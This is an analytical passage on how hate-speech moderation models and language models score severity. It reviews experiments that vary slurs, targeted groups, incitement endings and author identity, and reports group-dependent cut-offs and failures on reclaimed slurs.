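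OpenAI's moderation model scores lower at detecting threatening hate than at detecting hate. *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) gives the area under the precision-recall curve, a measure of detection for which 1 is perfect, as 0.79 for hate and 0.71 for threatening hate. Some of that difference may only reflect how rare threatening hate is, because the measure tends to be lower for rarer categories. The figures date from the model's release in September 2024.

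One method in *Beyond the Flag* used weighted OpenAI moderation scores to assign severity levels to the suicide posts. It put 69 of the 123 Behavior posts and 21 of the 54 Ideation posts at the top level, Attempt. According to the study, rating posts too high is safe in one sense because it leads to more attention, but too many false alarms can wear out the people who respond to them.

Some vendors nevertheless recommend stronger action as confidence rises. Protecto's *Scoring System* suggests warning the user when the toxicity score passes 0.6 and blocking the post when it passes 0.85. It also cautions that a high threat score doesn't always mean a literal threat. It makes sense to require more confidence for blocking than for warning, because wrongly blocking a post does more harm than wrongly warning its author. But the rule doesn't make the response proportionate to severity. If the slur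 and the mosque comment had toxicity scores of 0.98 and 0.55, a service using these thresholds would block the slur but wouldn't warn the person who may have threatened to burn down a mosque.

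## Experiments that vary slurs, targets and calls for violence

A model can agree with people about most comments and still respond to the wrong feature, such as the presence of a slur rather than how the writer uses it. Agreement figures can't reveal this, because slurs, hostility and threats tend to occur together in ordinary comments. Researchers can separate their effects by changing only one feature of a text and measuring how much the score changes.

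### Sentences built from parts

Fasching and Lelkes (2025), in *Model-Dependent Moderation*, did this on a very large scale. Each of their hateful sentences starts with "All" or "Some", names one of 125 groups and adds a hateful phrase. The phrases range from saying that the group is too sensitive to calling its members animals or a plague. Nearly every sentence then continues with one of 70 endings, which are of three kinds:

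- **Weak incitement (25 endings):** for example, that people need to protest against the group immediately.
- **Strong incitement (25 endings):** for example, that the group needs to be exterminated.
- **Specific calls to action (20 endings):** for example, "Let's burn their building down."

Fasching and Lelkes combined the parts in every possible way to produce 958,500 hateful sentences, or 7,668 for each group. They added about 380,000 friendly or neutral sentences as a check.

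Seven systems scored the sentences. Four were general language models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, Mistral Large and DeepSeek V3. These had to rate each sentence from 1 (no hate speech) to 10 (extreme hate speech) and decide whether it needed flagging. The other three were Perspective and the moderation services of OpenAI and Mistral. All seven date from 2025 or earlier, so the results are not a guide to current models.

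On a common scale from 0 to 1, the hateful sentences averaged 0.51 with Perspective, 0.57 with GPT-4o, 0.80 with Mistral Large and 0.94 with Mistral's moderation service. The other three systems averaged between 0.58 and 0.71. These averages aren't strictly comparable because the language models rated severity while the moderation services returned confidence scores.

GPT-4o's average corresponds to about 6 out of 10. That seems low, because 63% of the sentences contain strong incitement or a specific call to action, and only about 1% have no ending. The choice of groups may partly explain this, since the list includes Nazis, racists and Ivy League students, and a model may not classify even very violent attacks on them as hate speech.

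### The missing test of order

This design could show whether a system's scores rise as the same sentence goes from no incitement to weak incitement to strong incitement. Fasching and Lelkes varied the endings to make the hate speech more intense, but they don't report scores for each kind of ending in the main text or appendices. They could do this without new ratings by averaging the existing scores by ending and checking how often the scores for the same group and phrase are in the right order.

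The specific calls to action would need separate treatment because they aren't clearly worse than strong incitement. Bahador's scale puts a demand to exterminate a group at level 6 and probably a call to burn down its building at level 5.

In the published figures, hateful sentences containing the most severe anti-Black slur received an average score of 1.0, the maximum, from both Claude and Mistral's moderation service. Almost all of those 7,668 sentences must have received the top score, whether they called the group too sensitive or demanded its extermination. Incitement could therefore hardly raise either system's score when that slur was present.

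Mistral's service also did little to distinguish sentences about other groups. The middle half of all its scores spanned only 0.014, compared with 0.747 for OpenAI's service. The sentences differ greatly in severity, so a system sensitive to severity should score them very differently. Mistral's narrow range is therefore a bigger problem for a severity scale than OpenAI's wide one, which Fasching and Lelkes interpret as a sign of inconsistency. OpenAI's range doesn't prove that its service is sensitive to severity, though, because the service could also be reacting to the groups.

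The study has no human ratings, so it shows that the systems disagree but not which one is closest to human judgment. *AI Platforms Are Inconsistent in Detecting Hate Speech*, a news item from the researchers' own institution, the Annenberg School for Communication, describes two extensions of the work. One compares the systems' results with human perceptions of hate speech, and the other examines whether detection depends on calls to action or incitement to violence.

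### Changing only the target

Every group appears in the same sentences, so any difference between two groups' average scores must come from the groups' names. The table compares six of the systems on two groups.

| System | Woke people | Christians |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral's moderation service | 0.94 | 0.97 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.65 | 0.71 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.54 | 0.64 |
| Perspective | 0.51 | 0.59 |
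| GPT-4o | 0.46 | 0.59 |
| OpenAI's moderation service | 0.42 | 0.81 |

All six systems gave higher scores when the target was Christians than when it was woke people, but OpenAI's score almost doubled while Mistral's barely changed. OpenAI has a good reason to score the two groups differently, because its definition of hate covers religion but not political outlook. But a call to exterminate woke people is as violent as the same call about Christians. The score combines how extreme a sentence is with whether its target counts as protected, and a user who sees only the number can't separate the two.

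Averaged across systems, scores ranged from 0.50 for interest groups, such as animal rights activists, to 0.79 for race and 0.82 for sexual orientation. Slurs probably explain some of this gap. Judging by the published list, five of the eight names for sexual orientation are slurs, as are 15 of the 20 for race. The names for levels of education, which averaged 0.56, include nothing comparable. Using only neutral names would give a fairer comparison of the groups.

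Wang and Song (2026), in *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, come closest to repeating this kind of test on newer models. They used 421 templates from HateCheck, a published set of test statements. Each template was worded identically for seven groups. In September 2026, four models from Chinese developers labelled every version as hateful or not. All four had an overall balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracy on hateful and on harmless statements) above 0.95.

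Two of them nevertheless missed far more hate against women than against other groups. For each group, Wang and Song compared the share of hateful statements a model missed with its average for the other six groups on the same templates. The share for women was 8.3 percentage points higher with Hy4 Preview and 4.4 points higher with DeepSeek Flash. Hy4 missed 30 of the 325 hateful templates (about 9%) when they were about women, compared with an average of about 1% for the other groups.

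The models' explanations suggest why. Hy4 described "I really can't stand women like you" as personal dislike of an individual, but called the same sentence about trans people an attack on a group. Similarly, GLM-5.3-Flash called a threat to murder "that woman" a hyperbolic expression of frustration, but called the identical threat against "that trans person" hate speech.

The argument that a threat against one person isn't hate speech unless it mentions the person's group as a reason can't justify treating the two differently, because it would apply to the trans person too. If a service grades severity only after a model labels a comment hateful, this death threat would never get a severity rating.

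Giving the models HateCheck's definition, which lists sex as a protected characteristic, reduced the gap for women only slightly, from 8.3 to 6.7 points for Hy4 and from 4.4 to 2.6 for DeepSeek. Neither change was statistically significant. The definition also made Hy4 worse at recognising hate against immigrants, whom it doesn't mention. That gap rose from 2.9 to 6.7 points, and some of Hy4's explanations cited immigrants' absence from the list. Someone who writes a definition for a severity prompt should therefore check what it leaves out.

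Wang and Song tested only yes-or-no labels, not severity ratings.

### Cut-offs that depend on the group

A model can also use different cut-offs for flagging sentences about different groups. The four language models in the million-sentence study gave each sentence both a rating and a yes-or-no flag. For each model and group, Fasching and Lelkes fitted a logistic curve for the probability of a flag at each rating. They defined the cut-off as the rating at which that probability reaches 50%.

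A model that applied a single standard would have the same cut-off for every group. Mistral Large's cut-off was about 0.4 for Christians and woke people, about 0.5 for Asians and above 0.6 for anti-Black slurs. A rating of 6 out of 10 is about 0.56 on this scale, so Mistral Large would usually flag a sentence about Christians that it had rated 6, but not one with an anti-Black slur and the same rating. It also often refused to rate sentences with slurs, which makes its figures for those groups less reliable.

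For Claude and GPT-4o, the cut-off for sentences with the most severe anti-Black slur was effectively zero. At least for Claude, this result is less informative than it looks, because when a model gives nearly every sentence the top rating and flags it, there are few low-rated sentences from which to estimate where flagging would stop.

The moderation services of OpenAI and Mistral appear to use fixed cut-offs, at about 0.40 and 0.63, but a fixed cut-off doesn't guarantee that they treat all groups alike. OpenAI's average score for the sentences about woke people was only just above its cut-off, while its average for the same sentences about Christians was twice the cut-off. Fasching and Lelkes point out that any bias may have moved from the cut-off to the score.

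When a model's cut-off for flagging comments varies by group, the order of its ratings doesn't change, but its flags and ratings can imply different standards. A service that removes everything rated 6 or higher will remove different comments than a service that relies on the same model's flags.

### Slurs in friendly sentences

The systems disagreed most about slurs in friendly sentences, such as "All [slur] are great people." For friendly sentences without slurs, most systems averaged below 0.02, although Perspective and Mistral's service averaged around 0.1. When the sentences contained anti-Black slurs, Claude averaged between 0.86 and 1.00, while OpenAI's moderation service averaged between 0.02 and 0.14. Across all seven systems, the average was 0.62 for the most severe anti-Black slur and 0.52 for homophobic slurs.

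The systems showed some of their closest agreement when the same slurs appeared in hostile sentences. The standard deviation across systems was only 0.09 for hateful sentences with the most severe anti-Black slur, but it was above 0.2 for 98 of the 125 groups. So a test set that contains slurs only in hostile comments could make these systems look almost interchangeable.

A high score for the friendly sentence may be justified, because calling Black people great while using a slur for them still demeans them. Fasching and Lelkes regard such sentences as implicit hate speech. But Claude's scores are much harder to defend as severity ratings. They correspond to 8.7 to 10 out of 10, where 10 means extreme hate speech, so Claude rated a compliment containing a slur at or near the same level as a demand for extermination. A moderator using those ratings to decide what to read first could easily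 reach the compliment before the demand.

OpenAI's low scores would distinguish the two, but someone relying on them to find slurs could miss one. Without human ratings, it isn't clear how far above zero the friendly sentence should score.

Some systems also reacted to group names that aren't slurs. Mistral's service scored friendly sentences about white nationalists and Ku Klux Klan members above 0.99, while OpenAI's scored them 0.02 or 0.03. A high score is reasonable here because praising the Klan can itself express hatred. It is less reasonable for friendly sentences about "stupid people", which averaged 0.60 on Perspective.

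### Letting the rater see the author

A sentence such as "All [slur] are great people" doesn't show who wrote it, so a rater can't tell a reclaimed slur from an outsider's insult. A conjoint experiment can measure how much the author affects ratings when other features of a post vary too.

In a conjoint experiment, researchers set every feature of two posts at random and ask people to choose between them. Because of this randomization, posts by Black and white authors don't differ systematically in anything else, so any difference in how often people choose them must come from the author's race. In a hypothetical example, people might pick posts with a certain slur as the worse of the pair 60% of the time when the author is white and 35% when the author is Black. The author's race would then change the rate for that slur by 25 percentage points.

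Davidson (2025), in *Multimodal large language models can make context-sensitive hate speech evaluations*, ran such experiments with 1,854 people and with models that can read images as well as text. Davidson (2025), in *AI Reasoning Effort Mirrors Human Decision Time on Content Moderation Tasks*, a companion paper that appears to use the same posts and participants, describes the design in detail. The posts look like screenshots from X, and six features vary:

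- **Offensive term:** none, a generic insult, a sexist, homophobic, racist or anti-white term, or a reclaimed spelling of the n-word.
- **Swearing:** present or absent.
- **Text:** 50 messages about subjects such as sport, politics and work.
- **Author:** 50 profiles, with ten each for Black women, Black men, white women, white men and anonymous users.
- **Reply:** none, one that agrees or one that disagrees.
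- **Likes:** few or many.

Together these features give 7 × 2 × 50 × 50 × 3 × 2 = 210,000 different posts. In 2024, each participant read X's short policy on hateful conduct and then chose which post in each of 15 pairs was more likely to violate it.

Davidson found that the larger, more advanced models took context into account and came close to human judgments. But demographic and lexical biases remained, especially in smaller models, meaning that the models still reacted to who the author was or to particular words in ways that good use of context can't explain. Some were especially sensitive to the author's picture. Prompting could increase the models' sensitivity to context but not eliminate it, so a platform can't simply instruct a model to ignore who is speaking.

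An earlier version of this work, *Auditing multimodal large language models for context-aware content moderation* (Davidson, 2024), tested only GPT-4o. It reports that the model used context much as people did, and considered the author's race when judging racist language and reclaimed slurs. The model's judgments varied less with context when it had only the author's picture or only written clues to the author's identity. Some demographic bias persisted even with extra prompting.

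Telling a model the author's race can help it recognise a reclaimed slur, but may also lead it to rate harmless speech by the same person too harshly. In *Evaluating the Impact of Racial Cues on MLLMs Judgements* (Kamruzzaman and Kim, 2025), four open models rated how polite or offensive utterances were. They were far more likely to call an utterance "very offensive" when the text attributed it to a Black speaker.

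The companion paper contains some indirect evidence about order. People took about 4.5 seconds longer to choose when both posts used the same term or neither used one, compared with a median of 11.2 seconds for all pairs. Three 2025 models, o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4, also generated much more reasoning text for such pairs. People and models generally took longest when the terms were similarly offensive, and decided quickly between a racist or homophobic post and an innocuous one.

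If effort shows which posts seem close in severity, the models' sense of distance loosely resembles people's. A rise of one standard deviation in a model's reasoning went with only about one extra second of human time. The models also differed from one another. For example, o3 had unusual difficulty choosing between homophobia and a reclaimed slur. Effort doesn't show which post a model chose, so two raters could find the same pair equally difficult and still choose differently.

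None of these experiments measures severity quite directly. People chose the post more *likely* to break the rules, which isn't necessarily the worse post when both clearly break them. The 2025 models answered a slightly different question: which post moderators should review first. Davidson's posts vary slurs and insults but not calls for violence, so good results on them apply only to the lower part of the severity range.

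### Reclaimed slurs outside the templates

Real posts with reclaimed slurs seem to be much harder for models. In *Policy Over Purpose*, Chance and Chang (2026) tested eight language models and moderation systems, with Perspective for comparison, on 300 posts containing the n-word, a homophobic slur or a sexist slur. About half of the posts came from Twitter, and nearly all the rest came from existing hate speech datasets. At least five members of the relevant community labelled each post.

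Agreement between the systems and the community majority was close to chance, with kappas between −0.10 and 0.30 across the three slurs. It was highest for the sexist slur and lowest for the n-word, where nearly every system did worse than chance. Labeling every post as reclaimed would have been right about 59% of the time. Only two systems beat that, and only after the researchers added definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use to the prompt. WildGuard, a moderation model, flagged every reclaimed use as harmful.

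GPT-4o was one of the systems tested, so differences between models can't fully explain why these results are so much worse than Davidson's. Differences between the tasks probably matter more. Davidson's models were given the author's name and picture. Chance and Chang's annotators were told to suppose that the author belonged to the group, but the basic prompt for the models gave only a definition of the task. The models may therefore have had to infer whether the author belonged to the group.

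Davidson's posts also included only one reclaimed term, often paired with something obviously better or worse. A model could therefore do well on most pairs without being able to tell whether a particular use of a slur was friendly, which it had to do for Chance and Chang's posts.

Adding definitions helped some models and hurt others. For ShieldGemma, a Google moderation model, Chance and Chang added a sentence saying that reclaimed language isn't a violation. The model's estimated probability of a violation fell by an average of 0.13 for reclaimed uses and 0.06 for derogatory ones. They describe this as a uniform shift that didn't help the model tell the two apart. That seems slightly too pessimistic, because the fall was about twice as large for reclaimed uses. But since the estimates for derogatory uses also fell, a platform would miss more abuse unless it lowered its cut-off.

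Most of these systems are from 2024. *Flagged for Being Queer*, a USC Viterbi study from the same year, reports that five language models judged harmless uses of LGBTQ+ slurs by queer people correctly less than 24% of the time in some cases. Newer models still make some of the same errors. In Wang and Song's tests, GLM-5.3-Flash wrongly flagged 10.4% of the harmless statements about Black people, compared with at most 3.6% for any other group, and eight of those 13 errors involved reclaimed slurs.

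That result also shows why constructed sentences are useful. On statements that were the same for all seven groups, GLM's excess error for Black people was only 3.6 percentage points. Much of the apparent bias arose because HateCheck includes reclaimed slurs for only some groups. Researchers can rarely make this correction with real posts, because people don't write the same post about seven different groups.

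However, sentences built for experiments are a poor guide to how often a system will fail in use. Hardly anyone writes "All [slur] are great people", and real reclaimed uses come with jokes, shared history and replies from friends. The average scores also depend on how researchers build the sentences. Fasching and Lelkes ended nearly all their hateful sentences with incitement, so a system that scores ordinary insults low but threats high would look stricter in their data than on a real platform. These experiments are best for finding out what a system reacts to. To estimate how many comments it would rate wrongly, researchers need real posts, with enough information about the author for people and models to judge the same thing.
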